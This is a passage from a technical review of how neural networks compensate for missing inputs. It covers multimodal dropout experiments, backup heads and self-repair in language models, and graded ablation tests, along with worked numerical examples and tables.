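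Sui and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the text instead. Cross-attention networks scored 1.74 to 4.26 points below image-only references on the three data sets. The pattern also appeared on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, where the model's accuracy was 50.79% with complete input and 38.94% with the image removed, compared with 47.17% for the text-only reference. Shuffling the images reduced accuracy to 39.85%, which Sui and colleagues take as confirmation that images contribute substantially to the model's predictions. The model clearly relied on its images, but its accuracy with complete input was less than 4 points above the text-only reference.

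A small shortfall doesn't prove that a model adapted, because a model that ignored the image would have no shortfall either. Six of the 27 shortfalls are under half a point, roughly the size of the variation between training runs, and most of these are on Hateful Memes, where the image usually helped little. A model that answers "yes" to everything on a balanced yes-or-no test gets an F1 of 66.7 for the "yes" class, so scores in the high sixties leave little room for differences.

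A large shortfall can have causes other than a failure to reweight the remaining inputs. These models were never trained on empty images, and an unfamiliar blank can itself cause errors. Suppose the model in the two-input example correctly raises its weight on x2 to 1.9, but the blank also adds 0.9 to every prediction. Its error is then 2, the same as for the model that doesn't adapt. The slope test would distinguish the two models, because adding a constant to every prediction leaves the slope at 1.9.

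Much of the shortfall was avoidable. Sui and colleagues retrained three of the SNLI-VE architectures on complete and image-free versions of the examples together.

| Architecture | Shortfall, standard training | Shortfall, joint training | Complete input, joint training | Text-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 15.50 | 1.93 | 85.70 | 81.85 |
| CLIP with mean pooling | 2.37 | 0.21 | 75.22 | 76.52 |
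| BLIP-2 | 6.87 | 2.46 | 81.19 | 77.51 |

The cross-attention network is the most convincing case of adaptation. It scored almost 4 points above the text-only reference when it had the image, so it hadn't learned to ignore the image, yet it came within 2 points of the reference when the image was missing. The CLIP model's tiny shortfall is much weaker evidence, because that model scored below the text-only reference even with the image and may have been getting nothing useful from it.

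### Do rotated weights explain the shortfall?

Sui and colleagues also looked for the cause in the networks' weights. Each layer responds more strongly to some directions in its input than to others. The researchers measured the angle between the strongest directions in each multimodal network and those in its text-only reference, where 0° means that the two layers respond to the same directions. Across the 27 combinations, a larger average angle in the layers that mix text and image was associated with a larger loss when the image was removed, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences in scale between model families.

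In the cross-attention network with the largest loss, one of the mixing layers had an average angle of 16°, compared with 2° in the final classifier. The network's weights are the same whether or not the image is present, so these angles describe how training with images changed the network, not how it responds to a missing image. A large angle also doesn't identify the faulty layer. In two of the three basic designs tested on SNLI-VE, the largest angle was in the layer that processes the image, which carries no image information when the image is missing.

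Editing the weights is a stronger test. Sui and colleagues took one layer in each network and rotated its strongest directions three-quarters of the way towards those of the reference. In the cross-attention network, the score without images rose from 66.35 to 74.41, recovering about half of the shortfall, while the score with complete input barely changed. But the same kind of edit recovered only 0.01 of 6.87 points in BLIP-2, and an average of 2.0 of 6.89 points across the nine SNLI-VE networks.

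Even the cross-attention result is hard to attribute to rotation. Sui and colleagues compared their edit with a simpler one that moves the same directions towards the same target in a straight line. The simpler edit scored only 66.84, which is 7.6 points lower. But by the paper's formulas, the two edits would rotate a direction 16° from the target, the layer's average, by 12.00° and 12.02°. At 60°, the rotations would still differ by only about 1°. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the gap.

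### Which architectures cope best?

The losses in Sui and colleagues' study varied greatly between network designs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared designs more systematically in *MuteBench*, using six models on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets. They dropped each channel at random with a probability of 20% or 50%. For a 12-lead electrocardiogram, this can leave 4,095 different sets of leads, so a model has to share what it learns across these sets.

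The models belong to three families. Channel-independent models process each channel separately and combine the results at the end. The shared-specific model has one encoder for what the channels have in common and another for what is specific to each. Mixture-of-experts models route the data to specialised subnetworks. The next table shows how much lower the AUROC was than with complete data when, on average, half the channels were dropped.

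| Data set | Channel-independent (2 models) | Shared-specific (1 model) | Mixture-of-experts (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF (sleep stages) | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.089 |
| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Chapman (electrocardiograms) | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.061 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 0.067 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| Challenge-2012 (intensive care) | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.113 |
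| PPG-DaLiA (activities) | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| WESAD (stress) | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| HAR-UP (falls) | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.096 |
| CirCor (heart murmurs) | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that channel-independent models are the most stable when channels are missing, but in their results the shared-specific model, ShaSpec, lost less performance on eight of the nine data sets. One of the eight, Challenge-2012, doesn't count because ShaSpec's training had failed and it gave nearly every patient the same prediction. On MIMIC-IV, ShaSpec was the weakest model even with complete data, so it had less performance to lose. But on Sleep-EDF, Chapman and PPG-DaLiA, it had the best AUROC of all six models, both with complete data and with half the channels dropped, so its robustness there can't be a by-product of poor performance.

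An encoder that captures what the channels have in common may help the model substitute one channel for another. Flex-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, does nearly the opposite and learns a separate internal signal for each combination of available channels. On PTB-XL it lost 0.065, compared with ShaSpec's 0.019. That fits Le Morvan and colleagues' argument for sharing what a network learns across combinations, but the two models differ in many other ways, and one shared-specific model isn't enough to generalize about the whole family.

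Zheng and colleagues also conclude that a model's family predicts its robustness better than its size does. Their evidence on size is doubtful. FuseMoE is their main example of a large but fragile model, but they give its size as about 256 million parameters in one place and about 5 million in another.

None of these figures measures adaptation in a single model. Every model except Maestro, which hid channels by its own method during training, was trained from scratch for each rate of missing data, with the same kind of gaps in training as in testing. The fall in AUROC therefore combines the information lost with the difficulty of learning to predict from incomplete data. All six models faced identical gaps in the test data, so differences between them on one data set are some evidence about their designs. A change-of-slope test on the trained models could show whether the robust ones use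 the remaining channels differently when others are missing.

Zheng and colleagues also tried reconstructing the missing channels before classification. They trained a generative model to fill gaps in PTB-XL electrocardiograms, then trained three classifiers on the completed recordings. When whole leads were missing, filling them in lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with leaving zeros in the gaps. The generative model filled each lead without using the others, so it couldn't exploit relationships such as lead III being lead II minus lead I. In the two-input example, this would be like guessing x1 without using x2. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether reconstruction can work when the other inputs contain the missing information.

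## Is compensation inside a model triggered by the loss or always there?

A model can make up for a missing input by using the remaining inputs differently. Similarly, when researchers ablate a component inside a language model, the model's behaviour often changes less than expected because other components offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Researchers disagree about whether the loss triggers this compensation or whether the other components already responded to the ablated component in the intact model.

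### How components add up to an answer

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

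Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can calculate how much each one adds directly to a word's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare this direct effect with the result of an ablation:

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and nothing compensates, ablating it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

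### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of self-repair. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and they measured performance as Mary's logit minus John's. This margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

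Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two negative heads also attend to the name but lower its score. They then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, and the margin fell by only 5%.

After the ablation, eight other heads had the largest direct effects on the answer. Four of them had behaved much like name movers before it, while the others had attended to both names equally or mainly to the subject, John. Wang and colleagues called all eight backup name movers and described them as taking over when the regular ones are ablated. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly sets internal values to zero and so favors networks with backup components.

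### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and averaged over 15 replacements to reduce noise.

In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which lowered the leading answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

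The compensation was also roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in later layers' compensation between prompts. A component that always responds in proportion to the layer's output would produce this pattern, but so would one that becomes active only after the loss and replaces a fixed share of it.

McGrath and colleagues describe the two possibilities with a toy model. An early component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f to it. In the first version, f is always −x, so the later component always cancels the early one's output. In the second, f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes u if x changes. Setting x to 0 leaves the final output unchanged in both versions, at 0 in the first and at u in the second, although only the second has a backup that the loss triggers.

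### Compensation without a trigger

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of GPT-2 Small's negative heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and found that it works much like the first version. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which favours "war". In the sentence about Mary and John, it lowers Mary's score because the name movers have raised it. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers Mary's score by less.

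The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads work differently, but they also respond to the name movers in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Ablating the name movers removes this reduction.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to ordinary text, ablating single heads in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the right word's score even rose after the ablation. They identified two causes, neither of which requires the network to detect damage:

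- **Normalisation.** Removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. This effect made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda consider the figure only a rough guide.
- **Opposing neurons.** Suppose a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. In Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

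Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They also proposed a mechanism closer to a trigger, in which several heads may be able to do the same job and the first one signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal never arrives and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they found that backup heads began copying names when given the running sum in the state that the name movers normally read.

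### Turning a component's signal down in steps

A full ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether compensation grows steadily or begins suddenly. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of a component's signal. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin was the average logit of the correct answer's words minus that of the wrong answer's words. The experiment had four steps:

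1. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried much of the difference between true and false, which they called the core. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%.
2. They set the core's signal to a chosen strength, λ. At +1 the core has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value, which reverses the signal.
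3. At each strength, they measured the contribution of a later unit, E. To do this, they replaced the unit's value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. On the partner statement, they set the core to the same λ, so that it was equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
4. They fitted a straight line to the results at λ = +1, 0 and −1:

E = own + γλ

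Here "own" is what the unit contributes using information from elsewhere, and γ is the effect of the core's signal through that unit. The unit reinforces the core when γ is positive and opposes it when γ is negative.

For example, suppose that own = 0.2 and γ = −1, that the core itself contributes 3λ to the margin, and that the contributions add together. The last column shows a different unit, which changes its contribution only when the core's signal is nearly gone.

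| Core signal (λ) | Core's contribution | Unit with a fixed response | Unit with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In every row, the unit with a fixed response contributes 0.2 minus the strength of the core's signal. Removing that signal takes away 3, but the margin falls by only 2 because the unit's contribution rises from −0.8 to 0.2. Someone comparing only the intact and ablated models would see the unit go from harmful to helpful, even though its rule hasn't changed. When the signal is reversed, the core favours the wrong answer, so the unit helps the right one by opposing the core.

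The unit with a switch gives the same results as the other unit at λ = 1 and at λ = 0, so only tests at other strengths can tell them apart. The switch is also a fixed rule, because ablation doesn't alter the network's weights, but it responds only to the loss of the core's signal, while the other unit responds to any change in that signal.

The scale also shows why ordinary ablations can be hard to interpret. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 for the true statement, well past a full reversal, and λ = +2 for the false one, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Replacing the neuron's value with its average is close to neutral overall if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still be far from neutral for a particular pair.

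### What the dose study found

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that came after the core, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed significance.

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B shows how large the effect can be. It lowered the margin for true statements by 1.42 logits in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 when the core's signal was reversed. This neuron alone restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% of the margin lost on false ones. If the signal were removed instead of reversed, its contribution to true statements would be about −0.3 according to the fitted line, so it would still lower the margin slightly, but much less than in the intact model.

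The researchers then tested the lines at two strengths they had not used for fitting, +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because reversing a signal, unlike deleting a head, doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum.

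They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the line, all opposing the core. Five were backup heads, one was the third name mover and one was head 10.7, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. As expected, no head that the change could not reach had a reliable slope.

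Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, but it receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight. A curved response can therefore come from another compensating component between the core and the head.

A head with a negative slope can still raise the right answer's score in the intact model. The third name mover, for example, normally raises Mary's score, and its negative slope means that it contributes more when the other two are weakened. In the formula, such a head's positive "own" outweighs its negative γ.

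### How strong is the evidence for a fixed response?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that was there all along, but their evidence is limited. They chose units whose effects on the vocabulary were easy to recognise as related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the rest of the network. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, they used a single task. The responses are also linear only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and they level off beyond a full reversal.

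Even within that range, a straight line is only an approximation. The two extra strengths lay between the three used for fitting, so any smooth curve might have predicted them well. A quadratic curve through the same three points reduced the squared error by a factor of about six. The results are still evidence against an abrupt change in the average response.

The researchers compared the lines with averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and averaging could also hide switches. If a unit switched abruptly on every pair, but at strengths spread evenly between 1 and −1, its average response would still be a straight line. Plotting individual pairs would show whether this happens.

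### Are backup heads dormant?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) favour the opposite interpretation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describing backup heads as dormant until the main ones fail. When they removed GPT-2 Small's three name movers, the margin on their sentences fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those heads was a cause of the compensation.

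But these measurements can't distinguish a switch from a fixed response. The backup heads' initial contribution of 0.57 means they were not completely dormant, but even a contribution of zero would be inconclusive. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit contributes 0 while the core's signal is intact and 1 when it is gone, although its response follows the same line throughout. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads' response grew as more name movers were removed. That suggests a graded response overall, but the researchers removed a whole head at each step, so the result doesn't show how a backup responds when one head's signal weakens slightly.

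Their method is still useful for finding backups. They prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. So they compare the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads. Ranking heads by the increase in this effect identified the documented backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

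In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the compensation comes from reduced suppression. When they ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in the larger GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 logits came from suppression heads suppressing less, 0.51 from a net increase in the contributions of other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation.

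Released suppression is therefore only part of self-repair, but the other part need not involve a switch, since five of the heads that followed Ahmad and colleagues' line were backup heads, not suppressors. Gupta and colleagues also tested what backup heads respond to in Pythia, a family of open language models. When they blocked the retrieval heads' output only where it enters the backup heads, the backup heads did not compensate. The backup heads raised their contributions only when the whole network lost that output, so their response must depend on changes in other components. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes include such indirect routes, so the two results are compatible.

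Both the amount of compensation and the mixture of mechanisms behind it varied between models. When Gupta and colleagues removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution from six Pythia models, the three smallest lost none of their margin, while the three largest lost between 54% and 68% of the amount removed. Most of the compensation in the smallest model (410 million parameters) came from released suppression, while almost all of it in the next smallest (1 billion) came from other heads. These figures come from a single level of damage, and the mixture can change as the damage grows. When Gupta and colleagues ablated 20 or more heads in GPT-2 XL instead of ten, other heads and MLPs contributed at least twice as much as released suppression.

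### What this implies for missing inputs

None of these experiments removed an image, a sound track or any other input channel, so extending their findings from internal components to input channels is an inference. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted prompts, calls recovery from damaged inputs "a related but distinct problem" from compensation for ablated components.

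There is also reason to expect triggered compensation more often for missing inputs than for missing heads. A language model trained without dropout never loses a head during training, so there is no obvious training pressure to develop a special response to that loss. Training a multimodal model with missing channels does create such pressure, especially if the model receives a flag marking absent channels.

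Here too, an input's contribution can probably change without a change in the rule the model uses. If the text contributes more to an answer once the image is gone, the model may have switched to a different way of reading the text. But the text may also have been counteracting the image all along, and removing the image ended the conflict. The change-of-slope test can't separate these cases either if it compares only two conditions.

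Graded removal can help to separate these cases. In the two-input example, where y = x1 + x2 + noise and the correlation is 0.9, a tester can multiply x1 by a number that falls from 1 to 0. Suppose the adapting model changes its weights only when x1 is completely gone and the flag is set. The mean squared errors are then:

| Strength of x1 | Uses x1 and adapts | Uses x1, does not adapt | Ignores x1 |
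|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 25% | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| 0%, flagged | 1.19 | 2 | 1.19 |

The adapting model does better with no x1 than with x1 at a quarter of its strength. That reversal is a sign of a switch. It also shows that the model was using x1, which is easy to miss when looking only at the small difference between 1 and 1.19. The self-driving detector described earlier had a similar weakness, performing well with a blanked camera but badly with a slightly outdated image.

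Repeating the last step without the flag shows whether the model switches because of the flag or because of the input values themselves. For example, it might treat a reading of exactly zero as missing.

The intermediate steps must be realistic. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines only where the core stayed between two values it takes on real statements, but a photograph faded halfway to grey may be unlike anything in the training data. Fading may also leave the information intact, because a model could in principle amplify a faint, noise-free signal. Adding noise or dropping more and more video frames removes information more directly. As with the dose study, the tester should look at individual examples as well as averages, in case the model switches at a different point on each one.

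A bend in the curve can be a sign of failure rather than compensation. Garg and Beck corrupted prompts with changes such as deleting, replacing or misspelling words. They then moved the model's internal state in steps from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the corrupted one. After a quarter of the distance, the right answer's logit had changed almost exactly as a straight line predicted, whether or not the model answered the corrupted prompt correctly. At the full distance, the logit had departed from the line by the final layer about six to eight times as far on prompts the model got wrong as on those it got right. In that experiment, a sharp bend was more often a sign of failure than of recovery, so a tester also has to check whether the answer gets better or worse after the bend.

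## Does training with missing inputs teach a model to adapt or to ignore?

Modality dropout, a common way to prepare a model for missing inputs, hides whole channels at random during training. The developer usually replaces the hidden channel with zeros or a learned placeholder, and the model has to answer from the remaining channels. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, trace the idea to ModDrop, which Neverova and colleagues designed to stop a network from depending on particular combinations of inputs. The method needs no extra components and doesn't slow down the finished model.

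Sui and colleagues found that networks trained only on complete examples handle missing inputs badly, which is the case for using dropout in training. Dropout worked as intended on *PULSE* (2026), a data set of daily activities recorded with motion capture, muscle sensors and other instruments. Random dropout at a rate of 30% raised the F1 score by 5.6 points when motion capture was missing and by 7.4 points when the inertial sensors were missing, although only the first gain was statistically significant. The score didn't fall when every channel was present. The model still lost 14.2 points without motion capture, so it hadn't learned to ignore that input.

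A model trained with dropout may lose less accuracy when an input is missing either because it does better without the input or because it does worse with it. Both changes shrink the gap between the two scores, so you can't tell which happened from the gap alone.

### Training without a missing-input flag

In the two-input example, y = x1 + x2 + noise and the correlation is 0.9. If a flag marks the examples where x1 is missing, the model can learn separate weights for complete and flagged examples. It can then do as well as possible on both, however often dropout removes x1 in training.

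Suppose instead that zeros replace x1 without a flag, and that the model has a single fixed pair of weights. It can then only compromise between the two kinds of example, by minimising

(1 − p) × error with x1 + p × error without x1

where p is the share of training examples in which x1 is missing. The next table gives the best weights and the errors they produce.

| x1 missing in training | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Complete input | x1 removed | x1 swapped |
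|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% of examples | 0.48 | 1.57 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| 50% of examples | 0.32 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 75% of examples | 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

At a dropout rate of 50%, removing x1 raises the error by only 0.10, compared with 1 for the model trained without dropout. The gap shrinks partly because the error without x1 falls from 2 to 1.21, which is a real improvement, and partly because the error with complete input rises from 1 to 1.11. The swap error falls from 3 to 1.31 because the weight on x1 has dropped by about two-thirds, which means the model has partly learned to ignore x1.

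Most real networks aren't this restricted. A run of black video frames looks like nothing else in the training data, so a flexible network could learn to recognise it and respond, even without a flag. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly it learns from each channel.

### Why the easier input crowds out the other

Wei and colleagues explain the problem through the error signal used in training. Many multimodal classifiers score each possible answer by adding up a contribution from each channel. The signal for raising the right answer's score is 1 minus the probability the model already assigns to that answer, and every channel's part of the network receives the same signal. If the sound of a video clip brings that probability to 95%, the part that processes the images gets a signal of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the probability were 50%. The image part may therefore stop improving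 long before it has learned all it could.

To check for this, Wei and colleagues took the image encoder out of a network trained on sound and images together, froze it, and trained a new classifier on top. With this classifier, the encoder was less accurate than an image encoder trained on images alone.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) use the term "greedy learning" for a network's tendency to rely on the input it learns from fastest and neglect the rest. They studied networks with one branch per input and connections between the branches. For each branch, they replaced the information arriving from the other input with its average and measured the relative loss of accuracy. In a hand-gesture recogniser, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth video, while the depth branch lost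 1% without information from the colour video.

A single network could favour one input by chance, so Wu and colleagues trained dozens with different starting weights and learning rates. When both inputs were copies of the same data, the imbalance favoured each one equally often. When the inputs differed, the imbalance consistently favoured the same one, by about 0.4 on average for gestures. This suggests that the imbalance comes from a difference between the inputs rather than random variation between runs.

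Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023), in *A Theory of Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Learning*, worked out how long the neglect lasts in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network that combines its inputs in the first layer learns both at about the same time. One that first processes them separately learns one input, makes no progress for a while, and then learns the other. If y = xA + xB and xA has the larger variance, the ratio of the two learning times is

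tB / tA = 1 + (variance of xA / variance of xB − 1) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. If xA has four times the variance of xB, the second input takes 4 times as long to learn when the inputs are uncorrelated and almost 17 times as long when their correlation is 0.9. By the time the network has learned xA, the correlation lets xA stand in for most of what xB could add. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the network never learns the second one, which does no harm until the first goes missing.

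The network doesn't always learn the more useful input first. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, y = xA + 4xB, where xA has variance 9 and xB has variance 1. The network learns xA first because it has the higher covariance with y (9 against 4), although xB accounts for more of the variance in y (16 against 9).

Scarce data can make the neglect permanent. In a simulation with 100 input values but only 70 training examples, the network began to overfit the first input before it had learned the second. Stopping training when held-out error was lowest, a common precaution against overfitting, left the second input unlearned. Wei and colleagues cite a related proof in *Modality Competition* that a jointly trained network learns adequate features for only some of its inputs.

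The same theory suggests that the developer's choice of which input to hide matters. Replacing an input with zeros half the time halves its variance and its covariance with everything else. For inputs with variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, Zhang and colleagues' formulas then give the following learning times, measured relative to the time the stronger input takes without dropout.

| Training | Stronger input | Weaker input |
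|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1 | 16.8 |
| Weaker input missing half the time | 1 | 47.3 |
| Stronger input missing half the time | 2 | 2.1 |

In linear networks, hiding the weaker input nearly triples the time it takes to learn, while hiding the stronger one cuts that time by a factor of about eight. Zhang and colleagues' simulations of small non-linear networks closely matched their theory but didn't include dropout.

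### Speech recognisers that lost the benefit of lip video

Dai and colleagues hid the lip video in speech recognition, where it is a weaker input than sound. They trained five Mandarin recognisers with video-frame dropout rates from 0 to 0.7, and tested each with between 0 and 100% of the frames missing. The recordings come from homes where several people chat in front of a television, and about half of the speech in the test set overlaps.

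As the dropout rate rose, the recognisers' transcripts became more like those of an audio-only recogniser. Their error rates also increased less steeply as frames went missing, approaching the audio-only recogniser's flat line. Dai and colleagues also compared the encoders' internal values on the same complete recordings, and these became more similar to the audio-only recogniser's too.

The similarity on complete recordings is the strongest evidence that a recogniser ignores the video, because one that adapts should resemble an audio-only recogniser only when the video is missing. However, the audio-visual recognisers started from pretrained audio-only weights, so similar internal values could also mean that training had changed a recogniser less. Even then, the video would have had less effect on what it learned.

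The next table shows the percentage of characters that different recognisers got wrong.

| Recogniser | Complete video | Half the frames missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.14 | 25.57 | 26.65 |
| Gaps in every training example | 23.26 | 24.27 | 25.91 |
| Gaps in half of the training examples | 21.72 | 23.37 | 25.64 |
| Gaps in half, with distillation | 21.11 | 22.78 | 25.45 |
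| Gaps in half, with distillation and adapters | 21.11 | 22.78 | 24.94 |

Losing all the video raised the error by 5.51 points in a recogniser trained without dropout, but by only 2.65 points in one trained with gaps in every example. Of the 2.86-point difference, 2.12 points came from a higher error with complete video and only 0.74 from a lower error without it. The benefit of video over sound alone fell from 3.99 points to 1.87. A recogniser that had only adapted would have kept the whole benefit, so most of the apparent robustness came from making less use of the video.

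The trade-off was better when half of the training examples kept all their frames. The error rose by only 0.58 points with complete video and fell by 1.01 points without video.

Even the recogniser trained with gaps in every example still used the video. Dai and colleagues tested it on speech mixed with louder babble, a kind of noise absent from its training. It got 63.8% of characters wrong, compared with 75.8% for the audio-only recogniser and 55.7% for their own best system. It ignored the video only partly, and this reduced its accuracy most in noise, where lip-reading helps most.

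### Keeping the benefit of the video

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is the recogniser trained on complete video, and its weights stay fixed. The student has the same design and starts from the same weights, but it receives recordings with missing frames. Its training combines two goals:

loss = 0.1 × distance from the teacher's internal values + 0.9 × transcription error

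The teacher always receives the complete recording. To match the teacher, the student has to use the sound and the remaining frames to infer what the missing frames would have contributed. If the student ignored the video, it would match the teacher poorly whenever the video mattered.

With complete video, the student's error was 21.11%, almost the same as the teacher's 21.14%, and it was lower than the teacher's at every level of missing video. A recogniser that started from the same weights and trained with the same share of missing video, but without a teacher, had an error of 21.53% with complete video and 25.90% with none. Distillation therefore lowered the error by a little over 0.4 points in both conditions. Dai and colleagues report one figure per system, so it isn't clear how much these numbers would vary between training runs.

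Without video, the student still did slightly worse than the audio-only recogniser. Dai and colleagues therefore added adapters, small sets of extra weights that switch on only when the video is completely absent, and bypassed the video branch. The error fell to 24.94%, just below the audio-only figure of 25.13%. This model was designed to adapt to missing video, but some of the gain came from extra training audio, which lowered the error with the smallest adapters from 25.35% to 25.08%.

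Dropout did less harm on LRS2 and LRS3, two data sets with clearer sound and video. Dai and colleagues say it acted more like ordinary data augmentation there, which they attribute to the quality of the inputs. Clear video may be easier to learn from, but video may also add less when the sound is clear. *Dr. SHAP-AV* found that six recent recognisers did almost as well without video when the sound was clean. Under those conditions, a recogniser that ignored lips would score almost as well on complete input, so a steady score is weak evidence that a recogniser still uses them.

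### Depth maps with holes

A channel can also be partly missing in every training example. Rasool and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with depth cameras, which leave holes where they can't measure distance, such as on shiny or transparent surfaces. They measured the noise and holes of a real camera on a robot's wrist and reproduced both in a simulator. At the simulated arm's working distance, the wrist camera's depth readings were off by only about 0.19 mm, but holes covered about a sixth of the image.

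The main task was to pick up a cube. Rasool and colleagues used three image encoders: ResNet-18, which they trained from scratch; DINOv2, which was pretrained on ordinary images; and MoGe-2, a version of DINOv2 with further training on geometry. They also trained ResNet-18 policies to stack one cube on another. The policies received colour images, depth maps and a validity mask, which marks the holes. Each result is the average of eight training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 200 attempts. The first row gives success rates, and the other rows are in percentage points.

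| | Pick, ResNet-18 | Pick, DINOv2 | Pick, MoGe-2 | Stack, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with colour only | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
| Benefit of depth, no holes | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Benefit of depth, with holes | −1.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Reliance by blank test, no holes | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
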